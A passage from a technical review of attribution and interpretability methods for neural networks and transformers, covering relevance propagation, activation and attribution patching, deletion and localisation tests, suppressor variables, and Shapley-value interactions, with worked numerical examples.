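*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduces rules for propagating relevance into the attention weights. The first rule splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors, so when attention multiplies a weight by a value, each receives half. The same rule later divides the relevance of an attention score between the query and the key.

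Between these two steps, relevance passes through the softmax. If R(Aᵢ) is the relevance of attention weight i, the score sᵢ receives

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × Σₖ R(Aₖ)).

The formula comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the current input. Its constant term belongs to no input and absorbs some of the relevance. In the example, the attention weights receive 0.381, but only 0.210 reaches the scores. The keys and the query each get half of that.

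AttnLRP therefore gives the query a share, but that share can understate how much the query matters. If q is 3 instead of 1, the attention weight on "blue" is almost 1 and the output is 0.995. AttnLRP then assigns only 0.007 to the query, even though reversing it would still reverse the answer. This happens because the rule uses derivatives at a point where the softmax is so close to its limit that a small change in the query has almost no effect. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure when the scores are large but similar. Attention is then almost even, and a local expansion misses the large effect that removing one token can have.

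The relevance assigned by the softmax rule also depends on an arbitrary constant added to the scores. Adding 1 to both scores in the example, from (1, −1) to (2, 0), leaves the attention weights unchanged. But the scores' relevance changes from (0.105, 0.105) to (0.21, 0), because the rule multiplies by the scores themselves.

You et al. found a similar problem with equal splitting. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns 6 to the 2, 6 to the 3 and 12 to the 4. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same either way, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24. To see whether the order matters beyond simple arithmetic, they trained a small attention model without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits, then evaluated its two matrix products in either order with the same weights.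 The outputs agreed, but the correlation between the two sets of AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between these products, so the same direct test can't be run on it.

Conservative propagation gives all the relevance to the value and none to the attention weight. This is also a choice, like choosing which factor to freeze in Llama's feed-forward units. Neither conservation nor exact reconstruction determines which choice is right, because 0.762 is the correct total however the relevance is divided between the two.

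Both methods freeze the normalisation factor. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from deep Taylor decomposition, with zero as the reference point, whereas Ali and colleagues introduced it as a linear approximation. Deep Taylor decomposition can justify many rules, so the derivation adds little support for this one. Freezing the factor also hides one way tokens compete. An embedding with large entries increases r(x) and so shrinks everything else in the same vector, but the frozen map gives it no negative relevance for that effect.

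Mixture-of-experts models contain another softmax, which routes each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. A method that freezes this routing can't explain why the model selected those blocks.

### Relevance for positions

The usual relevance rules assign no relevance to positional encodings, although attention would ignore token order without them. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) treats the input as pairs of a token and a position, so that both can receive relevance.

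For older models that add a position vector to each token embedding, Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of each entry between the token and the position in proportion to their contributions. If the token contributes 0.6 to an entry with a relevance of 0.4 and the position contributes 0.2, they assign 0.3 of the relevance to the token and 0.1 to the position. They prove that methods which discard the position's share violate conservation.

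Most recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The rotation is another multiplication, so the position receives half of the relevance that reaches the rotated query or key. This happens in every layer, and the method keeps a separate total for each layer. The method only works if relevance passes through the attention weights, because no relevance reaches the queries and keys when attention is frozen.

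Bakish and colleagues compute one score per token by adding the positive parts of the token's relevance and its positional relevance, and discarding the negative parts. The displayed scores therefore need not sum to the output, even when the propagation rules conserve relevance. The method shows that a given token's position mattered, but it uses the same equal split and softmax rule as AttnLRP.

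| Method | Attention weights | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative propagation | Constant | Everything that determined the attention pattern |
| AttnLRP | Receive half of each product's relevance | Positions, and relevance that the softmax rule absorbs |
| Positional relevance, rotary version | As in AttnLRP | Negative scores, and relevance that the softmax rule absorbs |

Implementing such rules usually requires a modified copy of each model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead define them for 47 basic operations used to build networks, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program handled 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures without model-specific code. This makes the methods much easier to apply, but they still depend on how a programmer orders the multiplications.

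### Attribution graphs

Backward propagation also assigns scores to units inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find individual feed-forward units that affected a prediction. In one example, they changed the predicted word "Arctic" by switching off a unit associated with cold. But most units are harder to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute for a model's feed-forward blocks. The substitute consists of features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest set of features, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's for only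 about half the prompts.

To explain a single prompt, the method adds an error term to the substitute at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the substitute's reconstruction of it. It also freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, plus constant biases. An earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by the frozen linear map between the two features. The attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the predicted token.

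The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. It would do so even if every feature were useless, so the exact match is less informative than the share of the prediction that passes through features rather than error terms. An error term has no incoming arrows, so the explanation stops wherever one makes a large contribution.

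Because exactness does not test whether the graphs are right, the researchers checked them by changing features in the original model. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" through Texas features to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence for the path than the graph alone. But the paper also reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

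Attribution graphs share the main limitation of conservative propagation. In the example with the two keys, a graph could show a feature for "blue" contributing to the answer, but the arrows wouldn't explain why attention selected it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to this question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Before the softmax, an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If both are sums over features, the score is a sum over pairs:

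score = Σ over features m and n of (activation of m at the query) × (activation of n at the key) × (weight for the pair).

There are also terms for biases and for whatever the features don't reconstruct. In the example, the largest term might pair a "question about Bob" feature at the query with a "belongs to Bob" feature at the key. This explains the score but not the full attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. The term also depends on both features, so without the "belongs to Bob" feature at the key, the "question about Bob" feature at the query would add nothing to the score.

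## How closely do backward scores match the effects of real changes?

In the example network at x = (2, 1), gradient times input gives x₁ a score of −0.4, which implies that setting x₁ to zero would raise the output by 0.4. In fact, the output falls by 0.2. The change reduces the first unit's contribution to the output by 1.2. It also lowers the second unit's weighted sum, which raises the output because that unit enters with a minus sign. This would add 1.6 if the second unit's gate stayed open, but the gate closes and ReLU stops the unit at zero, so the output gains only 1.

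The score of −0.4 is still correct as a contribution, but it does not predict the effect of a change. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely scores match the effects of actual changes. Large networks have many gates, and transformers also have attention weights and normalisation factors that shift when something changes, so experiments are needed to find out how often such predictions fail.

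### Patching activations

Activation patching tests components inside a network. Researchers run the network on two inputs, replace one activation in the first run with its value from the second, recompute the later layers and record how the output changes. The table shows the results for the example network, with (2, 1) as the first input and (0, 1) as the second.

| Patched value | Change in that value | True change in output | Gradient estimate |
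|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 to 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| h₂ | 1 to 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Second weighted sum | 1 to −0.6 | +1 | +1.6 |
| x₁ | 2 to 0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The last column gives the attribution patching estimate, which is the change in an activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate is exact for h₁ and h₂ because the output is linear in them. The whole error for x₁ comes from the second unit's ReLU.

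Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and large language models can have tens of thousands of neurons per layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers therefore often use it to search a model, then patch only the most promising components.

### How large are the errors?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the two methods on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Across these combinations, attribution patching's average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error was 15% to 22% when the model had to work out which of two people received something, but 42% to 69% when it had to recall a fact. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of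 one attention head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when its true effect was the seventh largest.

To find the source of the error, Zhang and Wang expand the output to second order:

true effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, so earlier corrections based only on the component could not work well.

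Adding the second-order term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, the patch was so large that the correction overshot and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. The same five-step method cut the error from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on the task with two people, but left errors of 32% to 64% on the factual tasks.

A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. In one model, flagging components where this ratio exceeded 0.3 identified 89% of those with errors above 50%. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those flagged had errors that large.

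This warning would not work for the example network. A ReLU network is linear inside each region, so H is zero at (2, 1) and so is the second-order term. Splitting the change into steps does help, because later steps start on the other side of the boundary. If we lower x₁ to zero in five steps and recompute the gradient at the start of each, the predicted change is still +0.08. Ten steps give −0.08 and twenty give −0.16, compared with a true change of −0.2. The correction works better in language models because their smooth activation functions curve before their output gets close to zero.

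*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a similar sign error in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. For one type of change to the input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the true effect was negative. For other types, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones. The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching in this model was not significant (0.09).

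#### Errors that repeat

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors often recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many prompts therefore does not remove them all, as it would if they were random. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a component's error on one set of prompts was a good guide to its error on another. Within a single prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign.

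The last pattern makes it possible to correct the estimates with little computation, by measuring the true effects of a small, representative sample of neurons and shifting all the other estimates by the sample's median error. In models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, a method that combined this shift with exact measurements for the neurons with the largest estimates had 11% to 26% less error than one that used the same computing time to measure only those with the largest estimates. The sample must be representative, because shifting by the median error of the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

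Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less reliable. On factual completion, they cut the error in estimates of attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. On the task with two people, they raised that error by 52% in one of the same models. Zhang and colleagues suspect biased sampling, because they took their measurements mainly from components with large estimates. Anyone applying such a correction to a new task therefore needs some exact measurements on that task first.

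### Replacing the gradient with relevance

Relevance patching uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient set by a relevance rule. This coefficient is the activation's relevance divided by its value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward values but a modified backward pass.

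In a ReLU network, the basic rule's coefficient is the gradient, so relevance patching would repeat the sign error for x₁. In a transformer, relevance patching can do better only where its rule differs from the gradient, such as in normalisation. Suppose a layer divides a vector by its length, and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). The true change is (−1, 1). The relevance rule holds the length at 1, so it predicts this change exactly. The gradient predicts (0, 1), because a small change along the vector's own direction alters only its length, which normalisation removes.

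Freezing the length works here because both vectors have the same length. If the patch were (0, 2), the true change would still be (−1, 1), but the frozen map would predict (−1, 2). Freezing the length can therefore work well when one typical activation is swapped for another, even though it fails when a vector is doubled.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts and eight language models. Each prompt introduces two people and says that one gave an object to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The second prompt in each pair swaps the roles. The output is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. The table shows each approximation's correlation with activation patching, rounded to two decimals, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second. The residual stream is the running total to which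 every block of a transformer adds its output.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
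| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Relevance patching had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.20. The paper's abstract highlights the largest gain, from 0.006 to 0.956, for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large. For attention outputs, most of the improvement came from GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. The other six models gained only 0.01 on average, mainly because attribution patching already worked well on them.

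The weakest results came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. One model isn't enough to establish a trend with size, but the correlations above 0.9 come almost entirely from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation factors and the gates of smooth activation functions, but not the attention weights. Unlike in conservative propagation, changes to queries and keys could therefore still affect the scores. They expect better rules for attention to improve the results further.

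The direction of the patch also affects the estimate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes its gradients on the altered prompt and inserts activations from the original one. If we reverse our example in the same way, starting at (0, 1) and returning x₁ to 2, the gradient is 0.6 and the predicted rise is 1.2. The sign is now right, but the true rise is only 0.2.

#### From components to circuits

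A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour. To test one, researchers set everything outside it to average values and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this for Pythia-70M on sentences that require a singular or plural verb, such as one beginning "The secretaries near the cars". They used 300 sentences to find the circuits and 100 others to test them.

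Circuits chosen by relevance patching preserved about as much of the model's performance as those chosen by integrated gradients, which computed gradients at ten points along a path. With either method, about 100 interpretable features preserved most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 ordinary neurons to preserve half. These results support using relevance patching to find circuits with less computation. They are weaker evidence about individual scores, because the test changes many components at once.

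A method that works well for finding circuits can still score individual components poorly. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, which adjusts how gradients pass through attention and is designed to find faithful circuits. On individual attention heads, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases.

### Deleting parts of the input

Deletion tests mask the inputs one after another in order of score. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring inputs are masked first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are. The area between the two output curves measures the difference.

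*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Two were language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, and the third, scGPT, was built for gene activity data. The table gives the area between the curves. Higher is better, and the scales differ between models.

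| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma 2 2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, attention weights frozen | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| Relevance, AttnLRP rules | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Gradient times input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

On both language models, gradient times input was worse than a random ranking. Masking the genes it scored lowest did more damage than masking the ones it scored highest. Integrated gradients came close to the relevance rules on Pythia but did worse than random on scGPT.

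The researchers used this test to choose relevance propagation over the other methods and to select the rules for each model, so the results for the chosen rules are somewhat optimistic. Results for the two sets of relevance rules differ by only 4% to 15%, and neither set is better on all three models, so the table gives no reason to prefer one in general. But choosing between a few sets of rules can't explain the much larger gap between relevance and gradient times input.

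#### Words and image patches

For text, the improvements over existing relevance rules have been smaller. Bakish and colleagues compared their rules for positions with AttnLRP on three Llama models trained to classify film reviews. In one test, where higher is better, their rules raised the score from 0.779 to 0.796 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.803 to 0.806 for the smallest model. For Llama 3 8B without further training, they raised it from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-token prediction.

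Scores based only on positional relevance did almost as well. They reached 0.771 for Llama 2 7B and, at 0.374, beat AttnLRP on the multiple-choice questions. The words themselves may still have mattered, because positional relevance passes through the queries and keys and so also depends on which words attention connects. But the results suggest that two quite different explanations of why a word mattered are hard to distinguish with this test.

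The gain also depended on keeping a separate total for each layer and discarding negative values. Without this step, the result for Llama 2 7B fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. That comparison used the same film reviews and the same test as the main result, so it is not independent evidence for including the step.

Which method does better can also depend on whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring inputs are removed first. Bakish and colleagues compared the positional rules with AttnLRP on three sizes of a vision transformer. The positional rules did better in all six comparisons when they removed the lowest-scoring image patches first, but AttnLRP did better in three of the six when they removed the highest-scoring patches first.

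*Playing the Network Backward* tried 2,021 settings of the various methods and scored the selected ones on separate images. The best method still depended on the criterion. AttnLRP was best when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first, while the gamma rule was best on selectivity, another measure of faithfulness. When *Playing the Network Backward* selected settings for its own rule by faithfulness instead of localisation, the rule closed two thirds of its gap to AttnLRP on the deletion test but still did worse.

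### Does the map highlight the right place?

Localisation tests compare a map with the outline of an object or a box around it. They need no masking, so the network receives only normal images. But they assume that the network relies on the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and get a low score.

*Playing the Network Backward* shows this trade-off using a setting that controls how widely relevance spreads. Widening the spread reduced the share of relevance inside the object from 0.72 to 0.46, but faithfulness did not fall correspondingly. The broader maps also highlighted surroundings that the network used.

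A method's ranking can also depend on how a test counts hits. One test in the same study counts a hit if any of the highest-scoring pixels lies on the object. KernelSHAP, which scores whole patches of an image by hiding them in different combinations, came first with 96%. All the pixels in a patch get the same score, so the highest-scoring patch needed only one pixel on the object to count as a hit. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from that patch, KernelSHAP fell behind their own method.

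A low localisation score may reflect a fault in the model rather than the map. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) applied AttnLRP to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 100 questions about objects that were present in the image. The image received only 10% of the total relevance, and 27% of that share fell inside the box around the object. They took this as a sign that the model relied too much on the text.

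To test this idea, they adjusted the model's keys and values during each answer so that the image received more relevance. After seven adjustments, the share inside the box rose from 27% to 35%, although the method had no information about where the object was. Accuracy on a standard set of questions about whether objects are present rose from 80% to 88%. The relevance scores were evidently connected to something that affects the answers, but the adjustments changed the model's internal activations, so the improvement doesn't confirm that the original 27% was accurate.

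### What counts as the true effect?

The tests so far treat the measured effect of a change as the truth, but this effect depends on what replaces the original value. In the example network, lowering x₁ to 0 reduces the output, but lowering it only to 1 raises the output by 0.2, as the gradient predicts, because both gates stay open. If the average value of x₁ is 1, x₁ would therefore appear to suppress the output when inputs are replaced with their averages, but to support it when they are replaced with zeros. Gradient times input would match only the first result.

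Deletion also creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on. When half the words in a text are missing, the output may fall because the text is unusual, even if the missing words carried little evidence. Subtracting one deletion curve from the other, as in the single-cell study, removes some of this effect because both curves involve damaged inputs, but not all of it, since deleting one group of inputs may make the whole input more unusual than deleting another.

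ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this problem by retraining. It removes the highest-scoring inputs from every training example, trains a new network on what remains and measures the drop in accuracy. The new network has learned from the damaged examples, so they are no longer unusual to it. But the test now measures how much information the data contain without those inputs, rather than how the original network used them.

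A retrained network loses no accuracy if another input carries the same information as the missing one, as in the model that averages two equal inputs. A map that correctly shows the original network's dependence on the missing input would then appear wrong. ROAR is therefore useful for choosing which inputs to collect, but a poor test of whether a map explains an existing model.

### Networks with planted answers

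Another approach is to generate the data, so that the true relationships are known. The single-cell study simulated cells with 128 genes, each regulated by ten others. The researchers disturbed each gene in turn and trained a model to predict how the other genes responded. They then compared the relevance scores with the connections built into the simulation.

The relevance of the disturbance matched the planted connections about as well as the model's own predictions did. A score for the disturbed gene's normal activity recovered direct connections better than chance, but not the direction of their effects or the total effect through other genes. Actual differences between disturbed and undisturbed cells matched the planted connections much better than either score did.

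These results don't show that the relevance scores misrepresented the model, because the planted answers describe the data and the model had learned them imperfectly. The model's average error over all genes was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for a baseline that always predicted the average response. When the researchers removed the disturbance signal from the model's input, the resulting changes in output correlated with the relevance scores at 0.81. The scores therefore reflected the model much better than they reflected the simulated biology.

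How well the scores did again depended on the comparison. When the test covered only the six genes with the strongest response to each disturbance, the scores clearly beat randomly chosen targets. However, they did not significantly beat networks in which the researchers had rewired the connections but kept the number of connections for each gene. The scores had picked out genes that responded strongly, but had not separated direct targets from genes that responded indirectly.

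Planted tests are also much simpler than the problems they represent. The simulated data had 128 genes that followed linear equations, while the real blood cells in the same study had data for 24,071 genes. In the computer-generated scenes of CLEVR-XAI, maps could highlight the right object without depending on the network's answer, so matching a known location doesn't prove that a map explains the output.

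Capacity needs a different test, because it doesn't predict what happens when an input disappears. One could slightly change the true effect of an input, retrain the model and measure how much of the change the model picks up. In the one-parameter linear model with independent inputs, that share equals the input's capacity. Donier compared capacities with actual errors only in linear models. For non-linear layers, Donier checked the total capacity of a few hand-picked architectures but not how that total divides among the inputs, which is the part that depends on pseudo-random gates.

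## What can one score per input not reveal, even when the linearisation is exact?

A linear model needs no linearisation, but its scores can still mislead. An input may have a large effect on the output without carrying any information about the target that the model predicts.

### Influence without information

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, d. The second picks up only the disturbance:

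x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The best linear model has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. If s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are (3, 2) and their contributions are 3 and −2. The second channel gets a large score although the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians use the term "suppressor" for such an input, which improves the prediction only by removing noise from another input.

A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, compared with 0.04 for the second. The output of the best linear classifier has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, but this requires twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first. A surgeon who used these weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

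Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 3, so the model uses x₂ in the senses of sensitivity, contribution and removal. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether this is what people mean by "using" an input. The model's output is statistically independent of x₂, so knowing the heartbeat doesn't help predict the output. If the heart beat harder, both channels would change and the output would stay the same. Changing x₂ affects the output only if someone does so at the model's input and leaves x₁ alone.

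Both readings are correct, but they suit different purposes. An engineer deciding whether the second sensor can fail safely needs to know that the model depends on it, while a neuroscientist looking for the source of the signal needs to know that this sensor provides no evidence of it. Confusing the two readings can also lead to a false accusation, because a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex may be exploiting it or removing its influence from another input. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that attribution alone can't distinguish suppression from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a misleading cue. Deletion tests can't either, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse.

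#### Methods that take the data into account

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed how a range of methods score two inputs with correlated noise, one of them a suppressor. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a linear model to a network's outputs near one input) and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) all credited the suppressor. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same failure in relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, but acknowledged that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate.

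The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used the statistics of the training data. The simplest, called the pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the output. This amounts to multiplying the weights by the inputs' covariance matrix Σ. If s and d are independent with variance 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and

Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0).

Capacity involves the same multiplication, since Donier's constraint matrix is M = ΣB. If the model's only parameter scales the direction (1, −1), M is also (1, 0), and the suppressor has no capacity. If training can set both weights freely, each input has a capacity of 1, so capacity doesn't generally identify suppressors.

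In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend attribution by separating the two questions in their title. Shapley values require a rule for filling in the inputs that are not yet known. The interventional version ignores any relationship between these and the known inputs, whereas the observational version fills them in based on the known ones. Chen and colleagues found the interventional version better for telling loan applicants which changes would lower the default risk a model predicted. The observational version was better at finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response.

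The distinction between interventional and observational scores is useful, but neither version gives the suppressor a score of zero. If s and d are normally distributed, the interventional scores at (3, 2) are 3 and −2, and the observational ones are 1.25 and −0.25. The suppressor's observational score is not zero because the suppressor becomes informative once x₁ is known.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how this can mislead, using the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In the paper's model, 15% of patients have diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. A glucose reading of 135 implies a 66% probability of diabetes after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 3% after one with 85 grams. Carbohydrate gets a negative score because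 a large breakfast offers another explanation for the high reading, but the score could be misread as showing that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Scoring each input on its own would solve this case, because breakfast alone does not help to predict diabetes. But it would miss information that inputs carry jointly. Suppose two independent binary inputs are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the target is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither input alone helps to predict the target, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe instead compute Shapley values as if someone had set the other inputs by intervention rather than observed them, which gives carbohydrate a score of zero. This calculation requires a causal diagram of the data, which no backward pass through a model can supply.

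*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method that fits a linear model around one example, then uses nearby training examples to measure how each input varies with that model's output. On artificial images with non-linear tasks, it generally located the informative pixels better than other attribution methods. However, simple edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise. The proof that a suppressor scores zero assumes that inputs vary together near the example as they do in the whole data set. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the inputs instead become almost uncorrelated with equal variances, so the method returns something close to the plain gradient.

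### Inputs that work together

Suppressors complicate what we can infer about the data from scores, but interactions make it hard to divide even the model's own output among its inputs. Suppose a model has two binary inputs, both equal to 1, and outputs 1. It might be computing AND, OR or the average of the inputs. The table compares several measures, with (0, 0) as the reference. Each pair gives the values for x₁ and x₂.

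| Measure | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when that input alone becomes 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Rise from the reference when that input alone becomes 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Change when x₁ becomes 1 first and x₂ second | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

For OR, removing either input alone has no effect because the other is enough. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the output to 0. For AND, the two removal effects add up to twice the output. Shapley values, which average over both orders of removal, always add up to 1. But they are the same for all three models, so a user can't tell from them whether the inputs are both necessary, interchangeable or independent.

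A backward pass can also depend on how a network computes the function. One way to compute AND is

x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 1) the ReLU's weighted sum is 0, and software usually treats its gate as closed. The basic relevance rule then assigns the whole output to x₁. Swapping the two inputs in the formula gives x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which computes the same function, but the rule now assigns the whole output to x₂. Both attributions conserve relevance and reproduce the output exactly.

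In this example, the same software convention also determines the scores from integrated gradients, the path-based method. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), these scores depend only on the function and not on the network that computes it. But this guarantee requires the gradient to exist, and it doesn't exist along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which follows the line where the gate flips.

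#### Scores for pairs

One reply to these examples is to score pairs of inputs as well as single ones. The interaction between two inputs is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

This is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average, so it distinguishes the three models that have the same Shapley values. A positive value indicates that the inputs reinforce each other, and a negative value indicates that they are at least partly redundant.

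Converting the interaction back into one score per input requires a rule for dividing it. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises an existing method for always splitting interactions equally, whatever the shape of the function. Suppose the output is x₁²x₂ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. Raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the whole change of 1 is an interaction. An equal split gives each input ½. Integrated gradients along the straight path gives x₁ ⅔ and x₂ ⅓, because x₁ is squared. Either division may be reasonable, but the function doesn't determine which is right.

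Second derivatives at a single point can't measure interactions in ReLU networks, just as they couldn't correct attribution patching there. The network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) also computes AND for binary inputs, but its second derivatives at (1, 1) are zero, while the interaction is 1. To measure the interaction, a method must compare inputs that are further apart or follow a path between them. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) takes the path approach and builds a general theory of higher-order scores on integrated gradients. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) cites related methods for language models and for models that match images with captions.

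Scoring each pair of inputs may not be enough either, because the interaction between two inputs can depend on a third. In an OR of three inputs, the interaction between the first two is −1 if the third is absent and 0 if it is present. In an AND of three, it is 0 if the third is absent and 1 if it is present. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore measures each pair's interaction separately for contexts of different sizes. The computation required grows quickly, since a prompt of 2,048 tokens contains about 2.1 million pairs even before contexts are considered.

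Single scores could help narrow the search for interactions. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) measured synergy and redundancy between features from different kinds of input, and found stronger interactions between features with high individual scores. But the study considered only the top 30% of features from each kind of input, so it can't show how many strong interactions involve low-scoring features. A search based on the effect of removing each input alone would miss both inputs of an OR when both are on, because removing either one leaves the output unchanged.

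Redundancy also makes explanations unstable from one model to another. If two inputs are always equal, models with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) make identical predictions but rank the inputs in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each such model, stable across them and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The paper proposes averaging scores over many models, which treats interchangeable inputs equally but no longer ranks them against each other. An individual model's scores can still be correct for that model, but they can't establish which of the two inputs matters more for the task.

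### Can scores that add up predict the effect of a change?

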